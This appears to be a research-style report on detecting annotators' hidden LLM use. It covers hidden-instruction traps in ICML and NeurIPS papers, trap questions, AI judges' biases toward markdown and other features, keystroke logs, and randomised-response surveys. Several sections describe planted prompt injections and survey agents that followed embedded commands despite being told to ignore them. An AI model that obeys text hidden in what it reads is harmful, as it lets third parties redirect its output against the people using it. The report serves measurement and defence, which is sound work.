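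Repeat catches are only weak evidence of how often the trap works. Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each, and the trap caught the 506 in an average of 1.6 reviews each. If they had copied every review from an AI, and the trap worked independently each time, a catch rate of about a quarter would produce that average. If they used AI only occasionally, the catch rate could have been 80% or more.

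### Evidence of what the trap missed

Kim and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey after the conference. Of the 732 respondents who said they had been under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM, even though the survey excluded people the trap had caught. Even if they had used one for only a third of their reviews, that would be 7.5% of reviews, five times the share the trap caught. The respondents were volunteers, and the conference's most highly rated reviewers were overrepresented among them. Weighting the answers to correct for that overrepresentation raised the share who admitted use only slightly, to 23.3%.

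The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classified 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. If those classifications were all correct, the trap would have caught about 3% of the reviews involving AI. But the 48% that Pangram flagged isn't corrected for false alarms, and it may include reviews that people wrote themselves and polished with an LLM. The trap would usually miss those, because a chatbot that only tidies a reviewer's draft isn't given the paper.

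Reviewers who were allowed to use LLMs had less reason to hide it, and 91.5% of those surveyed said they had used one. The same hidden-instruction test flagged only about 2.9% of their roughly 34,000 reviews. They probably used LLMs mostly for help with reading or polishing, but 16.2% said they had used one to draft an outline or part of a review, which their policy also prohibited.

None of these figures measures the share of labels that AI changed. ICML comes closer with an experiment that randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. Among reviews of the same 940 papers, Pangram classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore reduced AI use, but much of it remained.

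Average scores in the two groups differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. This doesn't rule out sizeable changes to individual scores. If the permissive policy led to AI involvement in an extra 13% of reviews, and AI raised each of those scores by half a point, the average would rise by about 0.06, which is still inside the interval. Individual changes could be much larger if AI raised some scores and lowered others, because the changes would cancel in the average.

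### Catch rates for AI agents

Some people may have an AI agent, a language model combined with software that operates a web browser, do the whole job. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each complete a survey 40 times in early 2026. They told the agents to pose as people and ignore embedded commands, then planted several traps.

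Three of the traps were hidden instructions to write about an unrelated subject, such as a favourite ice cream. One caught every run of five agents but no runs of the other four. Another caught only one run out of 360, and the third caught none. Three hidden requests for the agent to reveal its own instructions also caught none.

The best instruction caught every run by five of the nine agents tested and none by the other four. Its overall catch rate of 56% depends on the researchers' choice of agents and on giving each the same number of runs. An auditor shouldn't expect that rate in a real workforce, where it could range from zero to 100% depending on which agents people use. Finding no planted phrases is therefore very weak evidence that nobody used AI.

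A checkbox invisible to people did slightly better overall. Every agent ticked it at least once, at rates ranging from 3% to 100% of runs. A checkbox doesn't need a written answer, so it could also work in tasks where annotators only click. It would catch agents that operate the page, but not people who ask a chatbot in another window and click the answer themselves.

### What carries over to annotation

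The guarantee against false flags applies to any written answer, as long as the auditor picks the phrase at random and the annotator doesn't see it. Rao and colleagues also tested hidden instructions on 52 grant proposals, and GPT-4o included the fake citation in 89% of its reviews.

The catch rate is less likely to carry over to annotation. ICML reviewers received a PDF that they could upload whole, while many annotators work on a web page, where the trap works only if the text they copy includes the hidden instruction. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a similar trap in a setting closer to annotation, where students paste the text of a take-home assignment straight into a chatbot. The paper does not claim that a missing watermark proves the work authentic.

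This method also depends on the length of the feedback. The average ICML review ran to about 3,500 characters, long enough that two odd phrases can pass unnoticed. They would stand out in a two-line comment, and an annotator who reads the chatbot's answer before submitting it would probably delete them.

A bare choice between answers A and B has no room for a phrase at all. In principle, an auditor could toss a coin for each item and hide an instruction to recommend whichever answer the coin selected. Unaided annotators would then choose the selected answer half the time, whatever their tastes, so the auditor would know the unaided rate without a clean arm. Suppose production annotators chose it 53% of the time, and those using AI would do so 90% of the time. Then

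AI-use share = (53 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 7.5%

The 90% would be as hard to establish as any other catch rate. The trap would also spoil the labels it influenced, so it would suit only test items that the developer plans to discard.

### Objections to concealed tests

The most obvious objection is that the test deceives people. ICML warned reviewers in its published policy that breaking the rules could get their own papers rejected, and that it might randomise and monitor policy assignments, but the policy didn't mention hidden instructions. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay critical of the conference, calls the test a "sting operation" and argues that mass peer review has already lost its meaning. The organisers reply that the reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, and that trust between researchers most needs protecting. They also say they aren't judging the quality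 of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

Others think the trap itself damages trust. NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes a NeurIPS reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, who objects to "treating your reviewers as suspects". Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and ran it at ICML, answers that researchers there gave it "overwhelming support". Shah has a stake in the method, but some respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues praised it too, although several of them also called it "already obsolete".

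Hidden text can also mislead honest people. Auer told The Transmitter that he sometimes converts papers to Word documents, and that this revealed some of the instructions. He thought the authors were trying to manipulate reviews and at first rejected the paper. The NeurIPS committee says it replies to reviewers who notice the instructions and tells them not to penalise the papers.

That reply doesn't help people who don't realise the text was meant to be hidden. Screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind and partially sighted people, may read out text that is invisible on the page. A blind annotator could mistake the instruction for part of the task and follow it. The statistical guarantee wouldn't protect them, because their answer would depend on the planted phrase, and a manual check for comments that mention the trap wouldn't clear them either. An auditor should test the files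 with common screen readers before using a trap, and let anyone flagged explain.

Telling annotators in advance that some tasks contain hidden tests would partly answer the complaint about deception, and a vendor can agree to such tests in its contract. But a warning may lead annotators to use less AI, or to hide it better, during the audit. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss its instructions in detail because doing so would make them less effective. An auditor who only wants to estimate how common AI use is has more freedom than a conference enforcing a ban, and can promise that no one will lose pay or work because of a flag.

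## How do trap questions expose AI-made ratings?

A rating or a choice between two answers can't contain a planted phrase, but an auditor can plant a whole item instead. A trap question is visible and looks ordinary, but AI systems and people tend to answer it differently. The auditor mixes several into the work and counts how often annotators give the trap answer, which is the one typical of AI.

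With a hidden instruction, the auditor can calculate how often unaided people will set it off. With a trap question, the auditor has to measure this in a clean arm, and also measure how often AI gives the trap answer. Suppose AI gives it 90% of the time, unaided people 10% and annotators in production 22%. The correction formula then gives

AI-use share = (22 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 12 / 80 = 15%

If AI always gave the trap answer, the share would be 12 / 90 = 13%. Provided the 10% is right, the share is at least that high, whichever chatbots the annotators use.

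### The dinner guest and the red ball

Two open questions in the 2025 survey by Xu and Malkin began as ordinary attention checks but turned out to work somewhat like traps. The first was "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Of the 46 participants suspected of using an LLM, 16 named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153. Alan Turing came up six times and Leonardo da Vinci five. Of the other participants, 19.0% named a performer, such as Taylor Swift, but only one suspected LLM user did.

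The second question was "What's the shape of a red ball?" Of the suspected AI answers, 80.4% contained "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6% of the other participants wrote "round" or "circle". Suspected LLM users also gave answers longer than one word more often, 41.3% of the time compared with 5.9% for the rest.

Taken at face value, the results give the dinner question a catch rate of 35% and a false alarm rate below 1%. The red ball question has a catch rate of 80%, but its false alarm rate could be as high as 31%, depending on how many of the people who wrote neither "round" nor "circle" wrote "sphere".

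These rates are for suspected AI users, whom Xu and Malkin identified by copying and pasting or by the participants' own admission. They had no independent record of who used an LLM. Their student pilot provides some support for using attention checks to detect LLM use, because LLM users and non-users gave different kinds of answers to one. The researchers therefore added another attention check to the survey.

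A bigger problem is that the suspected users and the other participants came mostly from different platforms. The suspicion rates on each platform imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk and 145 of the other 153 participants from Prolific. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the people on each platform. Many of the MTurk participants had related internet addresses, so a few people answering repeatedly could also explain some of the repeated names. But when the researchers informally asked the dinner question, ChatGPT often suggested Leonardo and Gemini often suggested Ada Lovelace, so AI use probably explains much of the pattern.

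### Choosing the items and confirming the gap

Trap questions need to resemble the ordinary tasks, since a question about dinner guests would look odd in a queue of harmfulness ratings. The auditor collects answers to a large pool of candidate questions from people working without AI and from several current chatbots, asking each chatbot several times to see whether its answer is stable. The auditor then keeps the questions on which most of the chatbots give one answer and most people give another.

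The auditor then collects fresh answers to those items, from new people and new runs of the chatbots, and calculates both rates from the fresh answers alone. Reusing the original answers would overstate the gap, because some items will have been selected by luck. Suppose the auditor tries 200 candidate items with 20 human and 20 AI answers each, and that people and AI both actually give the trap answer half the time on every item. The ten items with the largest gaps would still show an average gap of about 32 percentage points, which would fall to around zero on fresh answers.

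If an auditor overestimates the gap between how often AI and people give the trap answer, the audit can report AI use where there was none. Suppose the first round of answers leads the auditor to estimate rates of 90% for AI and 10% for people, but the true rates are 80% and 20%. If nobody used AI in production, 20% of the answers would still be trap answers, and the auditor would report an AI share of (20 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 12.5%. When more than half of the labels involve AI, the same mistake makes the estimate too low.

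After confirming that people and AI models rate the trap questions differently, the auditor mixes a few into each annotator's normal queue, with the same layout and instructions as everything else.

Items that AI can't solve are a poor choice for exposing AI-made ratings. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025) describes a test in which people read a number made of the same black and white specks as its background, so that it is visible only when the two move differently. In an online survey, 181 of 182 people read the number correctly, while GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed all ten attempts. Like the invisible checkbox, this test can catch AI agents but not annotators who read the number themselves and ask a chatbot for the ratings.

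*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and proposes including hard reasoning problems. It argues that models playing people from different backgrounds can convincingly vary their opinions but not how they solve such problems. This is only a suggestion so far, and it suits expert annotators poorly because they may solve the problems as well as an AI does.

### Trap pairs for preference data

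For pairwise preferences, the trap is a pair of responses that differ in a feature AI judges favour and careful people don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs by having an LLM rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as flattery, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions are LLM rewrites, the feature is the main difference between them. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

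GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The people came from Prolific, and if some of them consulted an AI, the true gap is probably wider.

Even a strong AI preference can't help a trap question tell AI ratings from human ones if people share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested reward models, which favoured answers laid out as lists but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the answer pairs that tested this preference. In a sample of the models' training data, human annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured.

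Formatting looks more promising as a trap. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which marks up headings, bold text and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time.

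Soumik also tested whether judges prefer padded answers, about 2.8 times as long as the originals. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, in 21 judges. The two studies have these five judges in common:

| AI judge | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Preference for longer answers (Soumik) | Position bias (Norman and colleagues) |
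|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +44 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 | 4.5 |

All figures are in percentage points. The two middle columns show the share of pairs on which the judge chose the version with the feature, minus the share on which it chose the other version. The last column shows how far the judge was from choosing each position half the time, regardless of which position it favored.

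Markdown is the only feature here that all five judges favoured, though GPT-4o favoured it only slightly. Suppose annotators in production chose the markdown version 63% of the time, and unaided people would choose it 57% of the time. If the annotators used a chatbot that chooses markdown 97% of the time, the AI-use share is (63 − 57) / (97 − 57) = 15%. If the chatbot chooses it 73% of the time, the share is (63 − 57) / (73 − 57) = 37.5%. If the chatbot is GPT-4o, markdown pairs give no usable estimate, because GPT-4o chooses markdown slightly less often than unaided people do.

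The human rate is at least as uncertain. Two people each judged 30 pairs, so even if all 60 judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be at least as wide as 44% to 70%. A rate of 63% in production is therefore consistent with no AI use. Markdown pairs also have a practical weakness, because formatting may be lost when an annotator copies text from a web page into a chatbot.

Length is harder to use because the judges disagree about it and results depend on how researchers build the pairs. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length, and found almost no link between length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. Those judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, which strongly preferred Soumik's padded answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with people about 419 answers, and in 248 of those cases (59%) it chose the longer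 answer while people chose the shorter. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found length a bigger problem than position for judges that handle images as well as text, but the effect of length varied by model.

Position bias can be large. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), an AI judge comparing edited videos chose the human editor's version 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. But a trap question needs a bias in a known direction, and many published figures measure only inconsistency. The eight AI judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) did not give the same verdict in an average of 31.4% of cases when the order changed, but random variation could also produce a figure like that.

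The direction of position bias can reverse between tasks. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, presenting every pair in both orders. Based on their figures, it chose the first text about 59% of the time in the readability task and 37% in the essay task. An auditor who combined equal numbers of comparisons from the two tasks would see it choose the first text 48% of the time and conclude that it had no position bias. The bias was also concentrated in pairs that were close in quality, so position traps need near-equal answers.

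Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why both orders are necessary. In their model, the log-odds of choosing answer A (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of answer B) are the sum of a quality term and a position term. Swapping the order changes only the sign of the position term, so

position effect = (log-odds with A first − log-odds with A second) / 4

If a pair is shown in only one order, a judge that usually picks A might prefer A or might prefer whichever answer comes first. The paper also proves that forced choices can't show how many people would have called the pair a tie. If the ordinary task has a tie option, trap pairs should have one too. This may also lower the false alarm rate, because people who notice that two answers say the same thing no longer have to pick one.

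All of these experiments tested AI judges directly. No one appears to have published a field trial that planted such pairs among annotators' tasks, so the catch rate in real work is unknown. It is probably lower than the rate at which AI judges fall for the pairs, because an annotator who reads both answers may overrule a chatbot that prefers the flattering one.

### When the models change

Traps go out of date because they depend on the habits of particular models. Suppose a new model replaces the one annotators were using and gives the trap answer only 60% of the time. If annotators in production still give it 22% of the time, then

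AI-use share = (22 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 12 / 50 = 24%

An auditor who kept using the old 90% rate would report 15% and miss more than a third of the AI use. The old rate can also make AI use appear to fall when it hasn't. If the true share stayed at 15% after the model changed, trap answers would fall from 22% to 17.5%, and the auditor would report a drop in AI use from 15% to about 9%.

Measured biases differ widely between models from the same company. Norman and colleagues found a position bias of 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4-mini, both released in March 2026. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which annotators may leave on, and warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without notice. The five judges in the table all came out in 2024 or 2025, so an auditor shouldn't assume that today's chatbots have the same bias toward markdown.

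Checking for this kind of decay is cheap because it needs no annotators. The auditor can rerun the trap items through popular chatbots throughout the audit, record the date and model version each time, and retire items whose gap has closed. It is harder to know which chatbots annotators use. If half of the AI-made labels came from the old model and half from the new one, AI would give the trap answer 75% of the time, and the share of AI-made labels would be 12 / 65 = 18%.

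### Leaks, unusual annotators and hard items

Annotators who talk to each other may work out which items are traps and answer those without a chatbot. In the original example, if they recognised half of the traps, the auditor would estimate a share of 7.5% instead of 15%. An auditor can look for leaks by holding back some confirmed items and introducing them later. If annotators give the trap answer much less often on the old items than on the new ones, while chatbots give it about equally often on both, the old items have probably leaked. Publishing a trap also spoils it, so the dinner question is now a weak choice for a real audit.

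Honest people with unusual tastes cause the most trouble when an auditor judges individuals. If every unaided person had an independent 10% chance of giving the trap answer on each of five items, about 1 in 100,000 would fail all five. But the same 10% average could come from one person in ten who always prefers formatted answers, and then 10% of honest annotators would fail all five. These people don't bias the estimate for the whole dataset as long as the clean arm has the same proportion of them. If the production workforce had more, so that its true unaided rate was 15%, the true AI-use share would be 9%, not the estimated 15%. The clean arm therefore needs many people, and more answers from the same few are no substitute.

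Using several kinds of traps helps because someone who likes markdown won't necessarily like flattery, and because it makes evasion harder. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that people can remove individual signs of AI use by prompting the model to avoid them. Combining several signs separated AI agents from people better than any existing detector they tested, raising the average AUC by 0.14.

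If annotators use AI only when an item is hard, the measured share of AI use depends on how hard the traps look. Suppose 30% of items are hard, and annotators use AI for 40% of the hard items and 5% of the easy ones. The true share is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%, but an audit would find 40% if all its traps looked hard and 5% if they all looked easy. The auditor should build traps at each level of difficulty and weight the results by how common each level is in production. This is difficult with position traps because they work mainly on near-equal pairs.

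A trap that measures AI use in annotators' ratings can't be relied on to measure it in their comments, or vice versa, because some people may use AI only for written answers, as in the survey by Xu and Malkin.

Trap items also exaggerate how many labels AI changes, because the auditor chose them for being items on which AI and people disagree. In the original example, AI changed at least 12% of the labels on trap items. If the AI matched people on 80% of ordinary items, the same 15% rate of AI use would change only 3% of ordinary labels. For the same reason, the developer should leave the trap items out of the training data.

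## What can records of annotators' work prove?

Detectors, comparisons and traps all rely on the finished label. The software annotators use can also record how they made each label. This record, called a provenance log, may include keystrokes, copying and pasting, time spent, and sometimes screenshots.

### What each kind of record shows

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
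| Keystrokes | Someone typed this text here, at a certain rhythm | Whether they were composing it or retyping a chatbot's answer |
| Copy and paste events | Text left or entered the page, and how much | Where copied text went, and why |
| Window changes | The annotator left the page for a while | What they looked at |
| Timing | An answer came too fast for anyone to have read the item | Whether slow work means thought, a chatbot or a coffee break |
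| Edit history | The order in which a comment took shape, including deleted words | Anything the annotator wrote elsewhere |
| Screenshots or screen recordings | What was on that screen, such as a chatbot's reply | Anything on another device, or between screenshots |
| Declared tools | What the annotator was willing to report | What they left out |

Logs are most useful for written comments. If an annotator types a draft, copies it, leaves the page for 20 seconds and pastes back the same points in smoother prose, an AI probably polished the draft. If the annotator copies the task and the whole comment then appears in one block, an AI probably wrote it. A text detector might flag both comments but couldn't distinguish AI polishing from AI authorship.

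Clicks are harder to interpret. Suppose an annotator copies a prompt and both answers, leaves the page for 40 seconds, then returns and chooses answer A. They may have asked a chatbot and followed its advice, asked and rejected its advice, or asked only after making up their mind. They may also have just pasted the text into a translator. The log is the same in all four cases, so it doesn't show whose judgment the click reflects or whether AI changed the label.

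Even so, logs can help auditors interpret a comparison of labels. The earlier estimate of 20%, for instance, could mean that annotators copied 20% of their labels from an AI, or that they consulted one on 40% of items and moved halfway towards its answer. If annotators appeared from the logs to have consulted a chatbot on about 40% of items, the second explanation would fit better.

### Pasting as a sign of AI use

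Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), at the Swiss university EPFL, made an early attempt to use such logs in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid MTurk workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. Around 1 June 2023, they collected 46 summaries from 44 workers and logged every keystroke and paste.

The estimate came from a text classifier like the one in their later Prolific trials. It labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written at its ordinary threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one, which produced the widely quoted range of 33–46%. That range reflects only the choice of threshold. The 95% intervals around its two ends together span 20% to 61%.

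The researchers used the log to check the classifier, with these results at the stricter threshold:

| | Worker pasted something | Worker pasted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier says AI | 15 | 0 |
| Classifier says human | 26 | 5 |

They took the bottom right cell as a sign that the classifier rarely raised false alarms. But with only five summaries, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 45% would still get them all right one time in twenty.

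Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. The classifier labelled 26 summaries with pasting as human, and workers often pasted phrases or long passages from the abstract they were summarising. So the researchers measured the longest passage each summary shared with its abstract. Of the 13 summaries where this overlap was below 10%, the classifier labelled 10 as AI-written, which suggests that the pasted text had come from somewhere else.

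If the classifier was right about all 46 summaries from MTurk, pasting had a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 84%. In their first trial on Prolific a month later, Veselovsky and colleagues found that 53% of workers copied and pasted. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by those workers and 9% of the others, which implies a catch rate of about 87% and a false alarm rate of about 36%. The gap between the two rates, which the correction formula divides by, was therefore 16 points on MTurk and 51 on Prolific for the same task. Part of that difference may come from the stricter threshold in the MTurk figures, but an auditor still can't assume that error rates for pasting measured in one workforce apply to another.

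### The copy-and-paste rules of Xu and Malkin

Xu and Malkin tried to make pasting a more specific sign of LLM use. Their 2025 drone survey had 250 participants in the United States, 150 from Prolific and 100 from MTurk, all with approval rates above 98%. They counted a participant as an LLM user if an LLM had composed or tidied at least one written answer. Code in the survey page recorded keystrokes, copied and pasted text, mouse activity, window changes and timing.

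Among those who were able to paste, 30.7% copied or pasted at least once, so a single event meant little. The researchers instead suspected anyone who met at least one of these conditions:

- They copied at least ten words of survey text and pasted at least ten words from outside the survey.
- They pasted at least once for every open-ended question. This catches people who show a chatbot a screenshot and so have no need to copy the question.
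- They pasted text that contained words from a chatbot's interface.
- They said at the end of the survey that they had used AI.

One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", the text of a button in ChatGPT's interface. The participant deleted those words before submitting, so the evidence would not have been visible in the finished answer.

| Group | Participants | Suspected | 95% interval |
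|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 4 (8%) | 2% to 19% |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 1 (2%) | 0% to 11% |
| Prolific, asked to avoid AI | 50 | 0 | 0% to 7% |
| MTurk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 41 (83.7%) | 70% to 93% |

The remaining 51 people, on MTurk, had copying and pasting disabled, so the researchers judged their answers by hand.

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the Prolific figures are imprecise. Four people out of 50 is 8%, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to nearly 20%. An auditor would treat those two rates very differently. Estimating a rate of 8% to within two percentage points would take about 700 participants, and even a sample that large would not correct any errors in the rules.

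Nobody knows how large those errors are, because there is no independent record of who used an LLM. The researchers wrote the rules after reading all the answers and logs. The rules flagged every answer the researchers had suspected, but this shows only that the rules match their judgment. The rules would also flag some people who didn't use an LLM, for example those who write all their answers in another program and paste them in.

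Xu and Malkin then tested other signs by how well they matched the rules. Flagging everyone who left the page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions matched the rules for 79.9% of participants. Flagging nobody would have matched for 76.9%, because the rules flagged only 46 of the 199 participants. The published scores imply that the page-leaving test flagged 24 of those 46 suspects and 18 of the other 153 people. Counting mouse clicks didn't help, since suspects averaged 71.8 and everyone else averaged 69.1.

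Completion time was no better as evidence. Suspects took a median of 606.5 seconds and the others took 372, but the difference could be due to chance or to most suspects coming from MTurk. Many of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues looked instead for unusually fast work, a test that would have missed at least half of these suspects.

### Missing records, second devices and retyping

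Some logs will be missing, like those of the 13.7% of participants who may have turned off Xu and Malkin's paste block. A missing log could result from AI use or a technical fault, so an auditor can only estimate a range. For example, if 14% of logs are missing and 20% of the rest show suspicious pasting, the share for the whole dataset is between 17%, if none of the missing logs are counted, and 31%, if all of them are.

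Blocking paste also removes the best evidence from the log. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, about a third of the researchers who took precautions had blocked it. A compromise is to block pasting but record the attempts. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In the main study, which blocked both and added checks for bots, 4.7% tried to copy or paste. Some of the others may have worked unaided, and some may have switched to a method that the log didn't record. A few participants who had passed every check still submitted identical nonsensical answers.

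The easiest way for annotators to keep chatbot use out of the log is to use a second device. An annotator can photograph the screen with a phone, send the photo to a chatbot, and click the answer it gives. The annotator pastes nothing, and the log shows at most a pause.

For a written answer, the annotator would also have to retype the chatbot's text. Xu and Malkin think few people would bother, because it saves no time. This argument is less convincing for short comments. On one open question, the suspected LLM answers had a median length of 31 words, which takes under a minute to type. Retyping also still spares the annotator from having to think of an answer, and annotators who know that the software records pasting have another reason to retype.

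Typing rhythm might expose some retyping, because people composing text pause to plan and go back to revise. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that a model could distinguish unaided from AI-assisted writing under controlled conditions, but leaves its performance in real settings to further research. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) applied seven features of keystroke timing to writing by 4,971 people and reached an AUC of 0.83. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine writers would catch about 38% of those who weren't genuine. Condrey works for a company, Writerslogic. The result still needs testing on annotators who are trying to avoid detection.

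Different AI agents leave different traces. When Xu and Malkin ran three agents on their survey in February 2026, Perplexity's agent entered text through paste events. Claude's agent produced neither paste events nor ordinary keyboard events, though the page did record other activity, such as mouse movements. Text that appears without keystrokes is therefore suspicious for now, but agents could learn to imitate typing.

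### What logging costs annotators

A keystroke log can include things that an annotator typed and then deleted, and a record of pasted text can include private messages that they pasted by accident. Typing rhythm can help identify a person, and Condrey's system makes this harder by rounding the timings to 5 milliseconds. An auditor could store only the length of each paste and whether the text came from the task. That would protect the content but lose clues such as "Ask ChatGPT" in the pasted text. Screen recording captures more than any other method, and Xu and Malkin recommend it only as a last resort.

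Secret logging is hard to defend. According to The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*, the EPFL researchers had ethical reservations about secretly recording keystrokes and doubted that it would suit larger projects. But, as with traps, a warning may change what people do. Xu and Malkin's consent form told participants that the page would record what they typed and where they clicked, so 8% may be lower than the rate in unmonitored work. An auditor can avoid some of this problem by using logs from ordinary production, provided that the contract requires the vendor to keep the logs and hand them over.

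### Asking annotators directly

Asking people whether they used AI is easier and less intrusive than logging their activity. Xu and Malkin asked at the end of their survey and promised that the answer would not affect anyone's pay. None of the 150 Prolific participants said yes, including the five whose copying and pasting had looked suspicious. On MTurk, 19 of 49 said yes. The log had flagged 39 people there, 17 of whom admitted using AI. Some of the people who said yes may have been clicking at random.

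Another survey of Prolific users found much more AI use. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants had used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), the survey had about 800 participants, and most of those who had used an LLM did so only sometimes.

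The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one question covered a single survey and the other covered all of a person's past surveys. If a third of people use an LLM in one survey out of twenty, only two or three people in a group of 150 would have used one in any given survey, and finding none would not be very surprising. If that third use one in one survey out of four, about 13 people should have said yes, so either Xu and Malkin's participants used AI unusually rarely or some of them lied.

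Many people hide their AI use. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 LLM users said they had used one secretly.

A ban may reduce admissions more than it reduces use. In the second Prolific trial by Veselovsky and colleagues, among workers who faced no technical barrier to using an LLM, 15.8% of those given no request admitted using one, compared with 3.0% of those asked not to. Use as estimated by a classifier fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The groups were too small for these results to be conclusive, and where copy-paste was disabled, workers asked not to use LLMs admitted it more often than those who weren't asked. Even so, self-reports from before and after a vendor bans AI may not be comparable.

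### Questions that hide each person's answer

Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, lets people answer a sensitive question without incriminating themselves. In the version that *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) calls forced response, chance sometimes dictates the answer. For example, each annotator might roll a die in private before answering "Did you use AI for the last item?" Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and everyone else tells the truth. The auditor never sees the die, so a yes doesn't show that the annotator used AI.

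If s is the share who used AI, then

share answering yes = 1/6 + s × 4/6

s = (share answering yes − 1/6) / (4/6)

If 30% say yes, the estimate is (30 − 16.7) / 66.7 = 20%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a false alarm rate of 1/6 and a catch rate of 5/6. Here the auditor chooses both rates, and so knows them exactly as long as people follow the instructions. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) sets out this choice of rates in a general form.

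The protection is only partial. When the true share is 20%, someone who says yes has a 56% chance of having used AI. A design that forces more of the answers would hide individuals better, but it would also make the estimate less precise. The die already has a considerable cost in precision, as these 95% margins for 1,000 people show:

| True share | Direct question, all honest | With the die, all honest | Sample needed to match the direct question |
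|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.4 points | ±3.7 points | 7.6 times as many people |
| 20% | ±2.5 points | ±4.3 points | 3 times as many |
| 50% | ±3.1 points | ±4.6 points | 2.3 times as many |

The tradeoff is worthwhile if many people would lie when asked directly. If half of the AI users in the second row denied using AI, a direct question would give a precise estimate of 10%, when the true rate is 20%.

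However, people don't always follow the die. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that some avoid the incriminating answer even when the randomiser calls for it, because they are reluctant to incriminate themselves falsely. If one person in ten always said no, the estimate in the example would fall from 20% to 15.5%.

The crosswise model estimates AI use without asking any annotator to admit to it. It asks two questions at once, such as "Did you use AI for the last item?" and "Was your mother born in January, February or March?", and annotators report only whether their two answers are the same or different. The auditor knows roughly what share of mothers were born in those months, and can combine that with the share of "same" reports to calculate the share of annotators who used AI.

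Its weakness is careless answering. If a fraction r of people answer at random, then on average

estimate = (1 − r) × s + r/2

If 10% of annotators answered at random, the model would estimate AI use at 9.5% when the true share was 5%. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting, 29.4% of participants gave useless written answers. If the same proportion answered at random, the estimate would be about 15% even if nobody had used AI. An extended version of the model can detect a tendency to prefer one of the two answers, but not random answering.

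Researchers have used indirect questions to study AI use by students. In *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (2025) used randomised response to study cheating with AI in exams. Igor Chirikov and colleagues used an indirect method in a survey of more than 95,000 students in spring 2024 and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov told Kapoor in an interview for UC Berkeley that the figure was conservative, partly because it left out students who didn't recognise that their use broke the rules. Annotators may be just as unsure what their guidelines allow, so an auditor should ask whether they used AI rather than whether they cheated.

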